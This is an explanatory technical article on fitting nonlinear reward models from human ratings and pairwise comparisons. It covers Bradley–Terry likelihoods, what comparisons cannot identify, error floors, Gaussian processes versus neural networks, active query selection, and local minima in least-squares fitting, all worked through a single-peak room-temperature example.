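# Learning nonlinear reward models from ratings and comparisons: estimation error and the choice of queries

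## Learning a reward function from ratings and comparisons

A reward model is a function, r(x; θ), that predicts how much a person values an outcome x, such as a robot's movement, a chatbot's answer or a room at a certain temperature. The model's parameters, θ, are numbers that an engineer fits to the person's judgements. Engineers use reward models when people can recognise a good outcome but cannot write down a formula for it. A fitted model can rank thousands of outcomes that the person has never seen, and engineers can use it to train a robot or a language model to produce outcomes with a high predicted reward.

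Collecting the judgements takes the most effort. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020), ten people taught a Fetch robot, a mobile robot with an arm, to play a kind of mini-golf with eight targets. The robot had no information about where the targets stood or which of them a person liked best, and it could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. People find it hard to put a number on a robot's movement, so they watched two shots at a time and picked the better one. Each reward model in the study learned from 15 such answers.

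Reward models for chatbots use far more labels, and the difficulty is finding people qualified to give them. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 comparisons between pairs of language-model responses. Three to five people judged each pair and justified their choice in writing, for a total of at least 120,000 judgements. More than 6,400 annotators took part. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers.

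Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information. In their experiments, they train a small neural network on 60 answers. The network has two hidden layers of 64 units, so the connections between those layers alone have 4,096 parameters. Sixty bits are too few to determine that many parameters, so the practical problem is which 60 questions to ask and how far to trust the resulting model.

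### Two kinds of answer and how to fit them

A rating is a noisy number that reports the reward of one outcome. Write y for the rating and suppose that y = r(x; θ) + ε, where the noise ε follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The probability density of the rating is then proportional to exp(−(y − r(x; θ))²/(2σ²)). For independent ratings the densities multiply, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

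log-likelihood = constant − (1/(2σ²)) Σᵢ (yᵢ − r(xᵢ; θ))²

The most likely θ is the one that minimizes the sum of squared differences, which is the method of least squares. If σ is the same for every rating, its value does not affect the minimizing θ. If a person rates more carelessly towards the end of a long session, the later ratings should count less.

A comparison is a noisy choice between two outcomes, and it needs a different noise model. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace back to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. In its original form every competitor has a positive strength and wins with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths. Setting the strength of an outcome to exp(βr(x)) and dividing through gives

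P(a chosen over b) = exp(βr(a)) / (exp(βr(a)) + exp(βr(b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(a) − r(b))))

The parameter β sets how strongly the person's choice depends on the difference in reward. At β = 0, the person picks each option with equal probability. With a reward difference of 0.5, the person picks the better option 62% of the time at β = 1, 82% at β = 3 and 99% at β = 10.

To fit the model, let aᵢ be the option that the person chose in comparison i and bᵢ the one that lost. Maximising the probability of all the observed choices is the same as minimising

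L(θ) = Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−β(r(aᵢ; θ) − r(bᵢ; θ))))

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Each comparison's term in the loss is close to zero when the fitted reward of the chosen option is well above that of the other. When the other option has the higher fitted reward, the term grows almost in proportion to the gap.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one score per outcome explains all of a person's choices, which can be false. For example, the model cannot represent someone who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. Other curves can also replace the logistic function. Bıyık and colleagues used the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probit model.

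The case for comparisons over ratings rests mostly on the standard argument that people compare more easily and more reliably than they score, which Zhao and Jun (2026) repeat in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. The evidence from fitted models is mixed. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports nearly equal scores on RewardBench, a test set for reward models, with 92.7 for regression on ratings and 93.0 for Bradley–Terry on comparisons. A model that used both scored 93.7. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) used ratings and comparisons of the same responses and found that regression did much better across a pool of base models. Part of that difference may come from the data, because the comparison set left out pairs that annotators could not tell apart.

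### A room with one best temperature

A small example makes the formulas concrete. Let x be the temperature of a room in degrees Celsius above 18, so that x runs from 0 to 10 and covers 18 to 28 °C. One person has a favourite temperature θ in the same range, and the reward falls away on both sides of it:

r(x; θ) = exp(−(x − θ)²/2)

Ratings carry noise with standard deviation 0.2, and comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 3. This is the single-peak example.

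Suppose the favourite is 22 °C, so θ = 4. At 23 °C the predicted rating is exp(−1/2) ≈ 0.61, and about 95% of actual ratings would fall between 0.21 and 1.00. At 24 °C the reward is exp(−2) ≈ 0.14. Given a choice between 23 and 24 °C, the person chooses 23 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−3 × 0.47)) ≈ 0.80. No comparison is certain, because rewards differ by at most 1. Even a room at 22 °C loses to one with a reward near 0 about once in twenty comparisons.

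Awalgaonkar, Bilionis and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Personalized Thermal Preferences via Bayesian Active Learning with Unimodality Constraints*, studied this problem with real office workers and also assumed a single peak. Their room took about half an hour to change temperature. After pilot studies, they concluded that comparisons would not work, because by then a person has probably forgotten how the earlier temperature felt. They instead asked whether the person wanted the room warmer, cooler or unchanged, and treated the answer as the sign of the reward's slope. Five to eleven questions were enough to find the person's favourite temperature. The single-peak example leaves out the delay and assumes that the person can compare any two temperatures from memory.

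### What comparisons cannot determine

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference r(a) − r(b). Adding a constant, such as 5, to every reward therefore changes no choice probability, and comparisons cannot reveal the constant. Researchers fix it by convention, and Fang and colleagues describe the common choices as making the rewards sum to zero or setting one of them to zero.

The scale has a similar problem. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves β(r(a) − r(b)) unchanged, so comparisons can't distinguish strong preferences with noisy choices from mild preferences with careful choices. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) removes this ambiguity for a reward made of weighted features by requiring the weights to sum to one. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) sets β = 1 and lets the rewards absorb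 the scale. The single-peak formula avoids both problems because its peak is fixed at 1 and its floor at 0, so β = 3 has a definite meaning. If the height of the peak were a free parameter h, comparisons could determine only the product βh.

*ResponseRank* (2025) notes that comparisons support meaningful reward differences only between items or features that similar comparisons connect. Suppose a person compares cold rooms only with cold rooms and hot rooms only with hot rooms. If each temperature's reward is fitted separately, nothing in the answers relates the two groups. A formula such as the single peak does relate them, but the estimated difference between the groups then depends on how accurate the formula is.

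Ratings do carry a level and a scale, as long as the person uses the numbers consistently.

### Nonlinear in the parameters

A reward model is linear in its parameters if it is a weighted sum of fixed features, r(x; θ) = θ₁φ₁(x) + … + θₖφₖ(x), where the θs are the weights. Otherwise it is nonlinear in its parameters. A model that is linear in its parameters can still curve as x changes. In the mini-golf study, the linear model used speed and angle as its features, so the shot with the highest predicted reward always lay near a corner of the region the robot could reach, never in the middle. Adding the squares of speed and angle as features would allow a peak in the middle, and the model would still be linear in its parameters. Such features have long been used with comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) cites work from 1973 with linear features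 and from 1993 with splines, which are curves made of joined polynomial pieces. The single-peak model is nonlinear in its parameters because θ is inside the exponential. A neural network is also nonlinear in its parameters, because most of its weights affect the output through one or more nonlinear layers.

It is easy to confuse this nonlinearity with the S-shaped curve of the choice probability. The S-curve does no harm on its own. Take one parameter, write z = β(r(a) − r(b)) for a comparison that a won, and let ℓ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)) be its term in the objective. The second derivative with respect to θ is

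ℓ″(z)·(dz/dθ)² + ℓ′(z)·(d²z/dθ²)

The first part is never negative, because ℓ″(z) = p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the observed choice. If the reward is linear in θ, so is z, and the second part vanishes. Every term is then convex, and so is the sum, which means a downhill search cannot get stuck at a local minimum above the global one. The same argument holds for any number of weights.

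The maximum-likelihood rewards may not be finite, though. When every outcome has its own reward and one outcome wins all its comparisons, the likelihood keeps rising as that outcome's reward grows. Fang and colleagues cite a 1957 result by Ford that a finite and unique solution exists if and only if, for every split of the outcomes into two groups, each group contains an outcome that beat a member of the other. Small data sets often don't meet this condition, and the usual remedy is to penalize large reward values.

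With a nonlinear reward, the second part is no longer always zero and can be negative. Its size depends on ℓ′(z) = −(1 − p), which is largest in magnitude where the model gives the observed choice a low probability. Convexity is therefore most likely to fail far from a good fit, where a search usually starts. Least squares has the same problem. In the single-peak example, a rating of 0.61 at 23 °C fits favourites of 22 °C and 24 °C equally well, but a favourite of 23 °C predicts 1.00 and fits worse, so a single rating gives the loss two minima. Further answers can make one of them shallower without removing it. A search that starts on the wrong side then ends in a local minimum, a value that no small change improves even though a distant value fits better.

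### Asking the next question

Since answers are scarce, it pays to choose the questions with care. Active learning does this in a loop:

1. Fit θ to the answers so far.
2. Estimate the uncertainty of the fit, for example from the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish a parameter value from its neighbours.
3. Give a query score to every question in the query pool, the set of outcomes or pairs that the person could still judge. One such score is the information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about θ from the answer.
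4. Ask the question with the highest score.
5. Refit with the new answer and return to step 2, until the budget runs out or the uncertainty is small enough.

Zhou and Biyik stop after 60 questions. Awalgaonkar and colleagues could stop once their 95% interval for the favourite temperature was narrower than 1 °C. Pools of pairs grow quickly. Eleven whole-degree temperatures make 55 pairs and 1,000 robot movements make 499,500, so the score has to be quick to compute. Random querying, the natural baseline, skips steps 2 and 3 and draws a question from the pool.

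Steps 2 and 3 both depend on the current fit. If the fit has settled on a favourite temperature of 24 °C when the true favourite is 22 °C, questions score higher if they would be informative about someone whose favourite is 24 °C. Random querying avoids this problem because it does not use the fit to choose questions.

### Four errors

Whether the loop has worked depends on what one measures. Let θ* be the true parameter and θ̂ the fitted one. There are four errors to keep apart:

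- The parameter error is the distance between θ̂ and θ*.
- The reward error is the difference between r(x; θ̂) and r(x; θ*), over the outcomes of interest.
- The choice error is the difference between predicted and true choice probabilities, or more coarsely the share of pairs that the model puts in the wrong order.
- The shortfall is the true reward of the best available option minus the true reward of the option that the model ranks first.

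The parameter error can be large while the other three errors are negligible. Suppose the true favourite is still 22 °C but the building can only offer 26, 27 or 28 °C. A fitted favourite of 20 °C is wrong by two degrees, yet the true and fitted rewards at those three temperatures are all below 0.001, the predicted choices are almost exactly right, and both curves rank 26 °C first.

Suppose the room's thermostat now has only whole-degree settings and the fit is 22.4 °C. The model still picks 22 °C, so the shortfall is zero. But the choice error is serious, because the model predicts that 23 °C beats 21 °C 80% of the time when the person is actually indifferent between them. Zhao and Jun object to the shortfall as a measure because a model can find the best of three responses and still put the other two in the wrong order.

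The opposite case, where a model has a low average error but chooses a bad option, is more dangerous. Suppose 100 options have true rewards of 0.00, 0.01 and so on up to 0.99, and a model predicts every reward exactly except that it gives the worst option 1.00. Its average error is only 0.01 and it orders 98% of pairs correctly, but it ranks the worst option first, for a shortfall of 0.99. Choosing the option with the highest predicted reward tends to select overestimated options, even when overestimates are rare.

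Zhu and colleagues prove that more data may not fix this problem. For a linear reward, the parameter error of the Bradley–Terry fit shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons, when measured in the directions the comparisons cover. But they construct a case with four options in which the expected shortfall stays at least 0.1 no matter how many comparisons are collected. The shortfall persists because some options seldom appear in the data, so they lower the predicted reward of such options before choosing.

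The mini-golf study may show the same split. A linear reward with carefully chosen questions and a flexible reward with random questions both predicted 62% of people's choices. But when the robot played each model's top-ranked shot, people rated the linear model's shot 3.4 out of 9 and the flexible model's 5.1. This gap is only suggestive, because the study had ten people and each score had a standard error of about 0.7.

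For language models, *RMGAP* (2026) reports that a leading reward model orders about 70% of pairs correctly, while even the strongest model finds the best of four responses only about 49% of the time. Much of that drop is expected, because the model has to rank the best response above three others, and three independent comparisons at 70% accuracy would all be correct only 34% of the time. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its benchmark scores strongly predict how well a reward model picks the best of several responses. The scores less completely predict the result of training a language model against the reward model, which also depends on whether the two models come from the same family.

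## Choosing the form of the reward model

The form of r(x; θ) determines which reward functions the model can represent, and fitting picks one of them. A narrow range of functions needs few answers and usually leaves a single best fit, but it may not contain the person's actual reward. A wide range probably contains something close to it, but needs more answers and makes a good fit harder to find. From narrow to wide, the usual forms are a weighted sum of hand-designed features, a weighted sum of a pretrained network's frozen features, a Gaussian process, a small neural network with all its weights trained, and a wide or deep network.

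### Weights on hand-made features

With hand-made features, the engineer writes the functions φ₁, …, φₖ and the answers determine only their weights. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues began with four features for a simulated car: keeping to a lane, keeping to a target speed, pointing along the road and staying clear of another car. Such a model can express any trade-off between those four features, but nothing else.

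Fitting the weights is a convex problem, and their uncertainty is quick to compute. Each comparison is one row in a logistic regression whose inputs are the differences between the two outcomes' features. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses the standard result that, with many answers, the estimated weights are approximately normal around the true ones, and their covariance is the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. With few answers, the engineer can instead sample from the posterior, the probability distribution over the weights given the answers so far. Neither method detects when the person cares about something no feature measures, which is the usual reason this form fails.

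### The error floor

A reward model is misspecified when no value of its parameters reproduces the person's reward. More labels then bring the fit closer to the best function the model can represent, but that function still differs from the person's reward. Its error is called the error floor.

The single-peak example shows how badly a model of the wrong form can do. Suppose the favourite is 22 °C, and the engineer fits a straight line, r = a + bx, where x is the number of degrees above 18 °C, to ratings spread evenly over the eleven whole-degree temperatures from 18 to 28 °C. With unlimited ratings, the fitted line is 0.34 − 0.023x. It slopes down slightly because more of the range lies on the warm side of the peak. The model therefore ranks 18 °C first, but the true reward there is 0.0003, so the shortfall is almost 1, the largest possible. The typical (root-mean-square) reward error is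 0.32, only slightly less than the 0.33 from predicting the average reward everywhere.

For a model with k weights and n evenly spread ratings, the expected squared error, averaged over the eleven temperatures, is

F² + kσ²/n

where F is the error floor and σ = 0.2 is the rating noise. Only the second term shrinks as labels come in. The table gives the square root of this sum for four models.

| Model | Parameters | 11 ratings | 110 ratings | 1,100 ratings | Floor |
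|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Parabola | 3 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Separate value for each temperature | 11 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Single peak | 1 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |

The model with eleven separate values is flexible, which makes its estimates noisier, but it is more accurate than the line even with only one rating per temperature. The single-peak formula is the most accurate because the true reward has that form. Its figures are approximate and assume that the search found the right minimum.

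Whether an error floor matters depends on what the model is for. The parabola predicts ratings poorly: its peak is 0.47, while the true peak is 1. But it peaks at 22.5 °C, where the true reward is 0.88, and that may be good enough for setting a thermostat.

The linear model also fails when it is fitted to comparisons instead of ratings. Fitted to all 55 pairs of temperatures, it gives colder temperatures higher rewards and so picks 18 °C, even though it correctly orders 35 (69%) of the 51 pairs with a clear favourite (the other four are ties).

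Misspecification also makes the fit depend on which questions the person answered. If all the ratings came from 18 to 22 °C, the fitted line would slope steeply upwards and predict a reward of 2.4 at 28 °C, where the true reward is practically zero. A correct model would approach the same favourite temperature from either set of ratings. This complicates active learning because the selection rule decides which questions the person answers. In Park and Collins's simulation, discussed later with the tests of active selection, a linear model stopped improving.

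No reward function r, however flexible, can reproduce cyclic preferences. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) describes models that take both options as input and predict the choice directly. These models can represent cycles, but they need a lot of data to learn that preferences are consistent where they are.

### Frozen features of a pretrained network

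Nobody can write a short list of features that make a chatbot answer good, so engineers take features from a language model. Zhao and Jun pass each prompt and response through a frozen copy of Gemma 2, Google's open language model, to get a vector h. The reward is the weighted sum θᵀh, and training changes only θ. These features can capture meaning and style in ways that hand-made ones can't, while the fitting problem stays convex and the same uncertainty formulas apply.

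The vector can have thousands of entries, though. When there are fewer comparisons than features, some set of weights usually matches every answer, so fitting the weights requires a penalty on large ones, and the result depends heavily on the penalty chosen.

Shen and colleagues add some flexibility by training a small network with three hidden layers on top of frozen features from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The fitting problem is no longer convex, but retraining on 10,000 labels takes only a few minutes on a GPU server. Shen and colleagues caution that the approach relies on informative features, and they leave open whether the best features for judging text differ from the best ones for generating it. If the frozen network discards what the person cares about, this model also has an error floor, which is harder to detect than with four named features.

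### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process puts a probability distribution directly on reward functions, without using a list of weights. Learning from comparisons then takes four steps.

1. **Choose a prior.** Before any answers, the rewards f(x) of any finite set of outcomes follow a joint normal distribution, usually with mean zero. A function called the kernel gives the covariance between each two rewards. A common kernel is exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)), where ℓ is the length-scale. With ℓ = 1 °C, the rewards at 22 and 23 °C have a correlation of 0.61, and those at 22 and 26 °C have almost none.
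2. **Multiply by the likelihood.** Each comparison contributes the Bradley–Terry or probit probability of the observed choice, computed from f(a) − f(b).
3. **Approximate the posterior.** The product is no longer a normal distribution. The Laplace approximation finds its peak and substitutes a normal distribution with the same peak and the same curvature there. Its covariance is (K⁻¹ + W)⁻¹, where K is the prior covariance matrix and W holds the second derivatives of the negative log-likelihood.
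4. **Predict.** The kernel carries the estimates over to outcomes that the person has never judged, along with a variance for each.

Suppose a person gives one answer, choosing 22 °C over 24 °C, with β = 3 and ℓ = 1 °C. Before the answer, the difference between the two rewards has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.32. After it, the Laplace approximation gives a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.80. The estimated reward for 22 °C rises to 0.32 and the one for 24 °C falls to −0.32. The estimates for nearby temperatures also change, rising to 0.22 at 21 °C and falling to −0.22 at 25 °C. The estimate for 23 °C stays at zero because it is equally close to both options, and the estimate for 28 °C hardly changes.

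For a fixed kernel, the function maximized in step 3 has only one peak, because the unknowns are the rewards themselves and the likelihood depends on differences between them. A Gaussian process therefore gives a flexible reward model that is easy to fit.

The Laplace approximation itself is less reliable. In the one-answer example, the exact posterior difference has mean 0.96 and standard deviation 0.90, and Laplace understates both. The answer makes large negative differences implausible but not large positive ones, so the posterior is skewed and its peak, where Laplace centres its approximation, lies below its mean. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020) gives another example in which Laplace heavily underestimates the mean for this reason. Expectation propagation, which approximates the likelihood one factor at a time, is slower but generally more accurate.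 However, it also fails to capture the skew in an example from *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020). Sampling avoids the problem and is practical for small data sets.

The kernel encodes a Gaussian process's assumptions about the reward function. A length-scale that is too long makes the model smooth away real peaks, while one that is too short means that an answer about one outcome provides little information about similar outcomes. The length-scale is usually chosen to maximize the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed answers averaged over functions in the prior. This outer search over length-scales need not be convex.

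Benavoli and Azzimonti give a temperature example in which an imaginary resident, Alice, has three favourite temperatures, one each for exercise, work and rest. A single-peak formula would therefore be misspecified. They first train the model on 19 of the 120 possible pairs of whole-degree temperatures from 10 to 25 °C, none of which includes 18 °C. Its posterior is then uncertain about whether she prefers 18 or 20 °C. After 40 pairs, which still leave out this comparison, the posterior gives a probability close to 1 that she prefers 20 °C. Alice's answers contain no errors, so a real person would need to answer more questions.

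### Gaussian processes against linear rewards

The best evidence for this form in robotics comes from *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023), which compared three learners: a Gaussian process with questions chosen for information gain, a linear reward with questions chosen the same way, and a Gaussian process with random questions.

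The experiments used three simulators: a car (four features), a robot that tosses a capsule into a basket (two features), and a swimming robot (ten raw measurements). Simulated people answered up to 200 noisy comparisons, and each experiment had five runs. When the true reward was a quadratic polynomial, the Gaussian process learned it better than the linear model, whose results varied widely. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster. The Gaussian process caught up in the simulators with two and four features, but with ten inputs it was still behind after 200 answers. A flexible model therefore needs more comparisons to learn a linear reward, even when its fit is convex, and the gap grows with the number of inputs.

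Chosen questions beat random ones in all three simulators. That result depends partly on the test set, which the researchers deliberately spread over different kinds of movement. They warn that a test set full of typical, uneventful movements could make random questions look as good or better.

The mini-golf study gave a similar result. The Gaussian process with chosen questions predicted 74% of people's choices, against 62% for the other two learners, and people rated its best shot 6.9 out of 9, the highest of the three. Its leads over both were statistically significant at the 5% level, though each person supplied only five test answers. The linear reward was clearly limited in this task because it always ranked a shot near the corners first.

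Computation time is the other limit. Standard fitting time grows with the cube of the data size, so ten times the labels take about a thousand times as long. In the simulators, choosing one question by information gain from a pool of 1,000 movements took over 80 seconds. Approximations exist for large data sets, but high-dimensional inputs remain difficult because few outcomes are then close enough for a label on one to help predict the reward of another.

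### Small networks and learned features

A neural network learns its own features. Even one hidden layer can approximate a wide range of functions if it has enough units. The fitting problem isn't convex, so different starting weights can lead to different rewards. There is also no exact formula for the uncertainty. Even a small network can fit a few dozen answers perfectly and still be wrong elsewhere.

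Katz and colleagues tried a compromise in 2021. They kept the four hand-made driving features and added one learned feature:

r(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + w₄φ₄(x) + w₅φₙₙ(x)

The learned feature φₙₙ is a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. Its inputs are the car's position across the road, its heading, its speed and its distance from the other car. The hand-made part gives the model sensible behaviour to start from, so the network needs to learn only what that part misses.

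Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 comparisons chosen with the hand-made features alone, then 75 standard test questions. The researchers trained the network on the first 70 comparisons and used the other 30 for validation. Because the result depends on the starting weights, they trained 40 networks per driver and kept the five that did best on the validation answers. The extra feature improved test accuracy by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 drivers. The drivers' best trajectories were almost identical under the hand-made features but differed from person to person with the extra feature.

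The one driver who did not benefit from the new model already had the highest accuracy with the hand-made features. That driver was also the only one for whom the new model's best trajectory was unsafe, so extra flexibility can do harm when a simple model already fits.

Two details limited what the network could learn. The selection rule did not take the learned feature into account, so it never chose queries specifically to help estimate it. Because the network's only input was the distance between the cars, it could not distinguish being ahead of the other car from being behind it. For one driver, adding an input that separates the two revealed a preference for being ahead. Without that input, some error would have remained however large the network was.

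### Do many parameters cancel the advantage of active learning?

Bıyık and colleagues justify using a Gaussian process partly by ruling out neural networks. They argue, without having tested one, that neural networks typically need tens of thousands of comparisons and have so many parameters that active learning becomes impossible or pointless.

The computational argument for this claim is that estimating information gain requires samples from the posterior, and a full covariance matrix for just 4,096 parameters would have almost 17 million entries. The statistical argument is that if the answers determine only a tiny part of the model, choosing the queries well may not help. But the number of parameters is a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because many changes to a network's weights barely affect its predictions. A Gaussian process has no fixed number of parameters and can still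 learn from 15 answers.

Zhou and Biyik (who also led the Gaussian process work) later tested five methods of estimating uncertainty in small networks. Each method started with 8 comparisons and received 60 more, on 12 simulated robot tasks with 12 runs each. The score was the area under the curve of held-out log-likelihood, which is higher when the model learns quickly. Choosing questions by information gain raised the score by 0.12 for an ensemble of five networks, by 0.04 for a Laplace approximation and by 0.03 for a method that samples only the last layer's weights. All three increases were statistically significant. The score did not improve for dropout, which randomly switches off units to imitate a set of different networks.

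So the claim is too strong. Active selection can help a network with thousands of parameters after a few dozen answers. But the paper's own method, which tracks uncertainty in only 200 directions of the parameter space, did not gain significantly from it (0.01, p = 0.077), and even with random questions it matched or beat the other four methods. Fitting the network well mattered more in this experiment than choosing good questions. With chosen questions throughout, the paper's method scored 0.21 higher than the Laplace approximation and 0.25 higher than dropout.

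The simulated answers followed the Bradley–Terry model, which favours every method that assumes it. None of the methods predicted choices well on labels from a crowd of real annotators, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to differences between the annotators.

### Wide and deep networks

A wide or deep network, such as a language model with all its weights trained, can adapt its features when frozen ones are inadequate. Fitting it is a non-convex problem, although very wide networks can behave almost like linear models during training (see the theory on query numbers). When labels are few, its main weakness is that it can learn accidental patterns, such as a link between length and quality, and make high-confidence predictions from them.

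Uncertainty estimates for large reward models are possible but always approximate. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses a Laplace approximation to give each response's score a mean and a variance. An ensemble multiplies the training compute by the number of members. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether their method would work for reward models as large as today's language models.

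### A procedure for choosing

The numbers of labels below are rough guides drawn from these experiments, and noisier answers would raise them.

1. Set aside some randomly drawn questions as a test set, and ask a few of them twice. If a person gives the same answer 68% of the time and the questions are about equally hard, even a perfect model would predict only 80% of the answers.
2. Fit weights to the best features available. If there is a good reason to expect a particular shape, such as a single peak, fit that formula too.
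3. Fit a more flexible model to the same answers. If it predicts the test answers clearly better, the simple model has probably reached its floor. If neither model improves with more labels and both are near the limit from step 1, the noise is to blame and a larger model won't help.
4. With fewer than about 100 answers and up to four or so inputs, use a Gaussian process. With ten or more inputs, stay with weighted features unless step 3 shows a floor, and then add one learned feature before replacing the whole model.
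5. For text or images, start with a penalized linear model on frozen features. Move to a small network on top of them once there are several hundred labels. Train the whole network only when there are many thousands, or when the frozen features clearly miss something that matters.
6. If the uncertainty estimates will choose the questions, check them before relying on them. Among answers that the model predicts with 80% confidence, about 80% should turn out as predicted. When a network fails this check, treating only its last layer as uncertain is a cheap thing to try first: in Zhou and Biyik's experiment, that did about as well as their own method, though their sampler was slow.

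## Fitting the model when there are several local minima

Fitting a reward model means searching for the θ that best matches the answers. If the reward is linear in θ, any downhill search will find it. With a nonlinear reward, the search can stop at a poor fit when a much better one exists, or the best fit can itself be wrong because the answers are few and noisy. More computing can fix the first problem, but only more answers or better assumptions can fix the second.

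### Two ratings and three regions

In the single-peak example, suppose the person's favourite temperature is 25 °C. So far they have given 0.30 to a room at 20 °C and 0.00 to a room at 22 °C. In degrees above 18, the true favourite is θ = 7 and the ratings are 0.30 at x = 2 and 0.00 at x = 4. Least squares minimizes

S(θ) = (0.30 − exp(−(2 − θ)²/2))² + (0.00 − exp(−(4 − θ)²/2))²

| θ | S(θ) | Feature |
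|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.00 | global minimum |
| 2.07 | 0.51 | ridge |
| 2.74 | 0.42 | poor local minimum |
| 4.05 | 1.03 | ridge |
| 7 | 0.09 | plateau (the true favourite) |
| 10 | 0.09 | plateau |

At θ = 0.45 the model predicts 0.30 and 0.002, an almost perfect fit. At θ = 2.74 it predicts 0.76 and 0.45, both far too high. Moving θ slightly to the left makes the first prediction worse, and moving it slightly to the right makes the second worse, so the search gets stuck there. For θ from about 7 to 10, the model predicts almost zero for both rooms, so the sum of squared errors stays at 0.30² = 0.09.

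Gradient descent repeats the step θ ← θ − ηS′(θ), where S′ is the slope and η is the step size, here 0.1. At θ = 3 the slope is 0.36, so the first step goes to 2.96. After a few dozen steps the search settles at 2.74. It can't reach the global minimum because that lies beyond the ridge at 2.07, and the steps only go downhill.

At θ = 8 the slope is about −0.0000008, so a thousand steps from there move θ by less than 0.0001, in the direction away from the true favourite. A program that starts there and stops when the slope is close to zero will return 8. There is another local minimum at 9.12, but it is only about two trillionths deep.

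If the starting value is drawn uniformly from 0 to 10, the search has about a 21% chance of reaching the best fit and a 20% chance of stopping at 2.74. Otherwise it ends on the plateau.

### A good search can find the wrong answer

The best fit puts the favourite at 18.45 °C, more than six degrees too low. A thermostat with whole-degree settings would be set to 18 °C, where the true reward is practically zero. A better optimizer would not help, because the search already found the best fit. The error comes from the rating of 0.30 at 20 °C. The true reward there is almost zero, so the noise was 1.5 standard deviations above its mean, and noise at least that high occurs about once in 15 ratings. The search that stalled at θ = 8 ended much closer to the truth, but only by luck.

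How much to trust the best fit depends on the difference in S. With normal noise, the likelihood of one θ relative to another is exp(ΔS/(2σ²)), where ΔS is the difference between their sums and σ = 0.2. The likelihood of the best fit is only about three times that of the truth, but about 180 times that of the local minimum at 2.74. So the two ratings are good evidence against 2.74 and weak evidence against the plateau.

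The probability of each region also depends on its width. If every favourite temperature from 18 to 28 °C was equally plausible before the ratings, the probability is now 62% that θ is above 4 and 38% that it is below 2. The best single fit is below 2, but the region above 4 is more probable because the plateau there is much wider.

Suppose the person now gives 1.00 to a room at 25 °C. The best fit moves to about θ = 7.1, where the sum is still 0.09, and the sum at θ = 0.45 rises to 1.0. But the new rating's term is almost flat around 0.45 and 2.74, so both are still local minima, and about 40% of random starts still end at one of them. New questions can also add local minima, which matters when a rule chooses questions based on the current fit.

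Comparisons have the same difficulty. Suppose the person compares the rooms at 20 and 22 °C instead of rating them. Someone whose favourite is 25 °C finds both unpleasant and picks 20 °C 49% of the time. If they pick it, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at θ = 1.8, where it is 0.07. It rises to 2.7 at θ = 4.2 and then falls to a plateau at about 0.7, the loss when the model gives both rooms equal probability. A nearly random choice has therefore produced a deep minimum five degrees from the person's true favourite.

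### Gauss–Newton and Levenberg–Marquardt steps

Gradient descent uses only the slope. Two standard methods for least squares also use an estimate of the curvature. Write eᵢ = r(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ for the error on rating i, and let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each prediction with respect to each parameter. The Gauss–Newton method replaces every prediction with its tangent line and jumps to the minimum of the resulting linear problem. Its step s solves

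(JᵀJ)s = −Jᵀe

The Levenberg–Marquardt method adds a damping term μ > 0:

(JᵀJ + μI)s = −Jᵀe

When μ is small, the Levenberg–Marquardt step is close to the Gauss–Newton step. When μ is large, it is a short step in the direction of steepest descent. Hoang and Lewis (2026), in *Adaptive Hybrid Subspace Levenberg–Marquardt Algorithm with Adequacy Monitor*, describe the usual rule, which is to lower μ after a step that reduces the error well and raise it after one that does not. They note that Gauss–Newton converges fast near a solution with small errors, but may fail when it starts far from the solution or when the Jacobian is ill-conditioned (the data barely constrain some directions).

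In the single-peak example, Gauss–Newton goes from θ = 3 to 2.75 in one step and to 2.74 in the next. It reaches the same poor minimum as gradient descent, but much faster.

On the plateau J is almost zero, so the step is the ratio of two tiny numbers and can take almost any value. With only the rating at 20 °C, the Gauss–Newton step from θ = 8 would be about −3.3 million degrees. With both ratings, the step from 8 is +0.23, and further steps lead to the meaningless dip at 9.12. From θ = 10, the method jumps back to 6.5, where the fit is slightly worse.

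Levenberg–Marquardt is safer than Gauss–Newton, but neither method can find the true favourite, because the two ratings do not determine where on the plateau it is. With μ = 0.01, the first Levenberg–Marquardt step from θ = 8 is 0.00004 and reduces S by less than one part in a billion, so many stopping rules would end the search there. If the search continues, each successful step lowers μ, and the steps approach those of Gauss–Newton.

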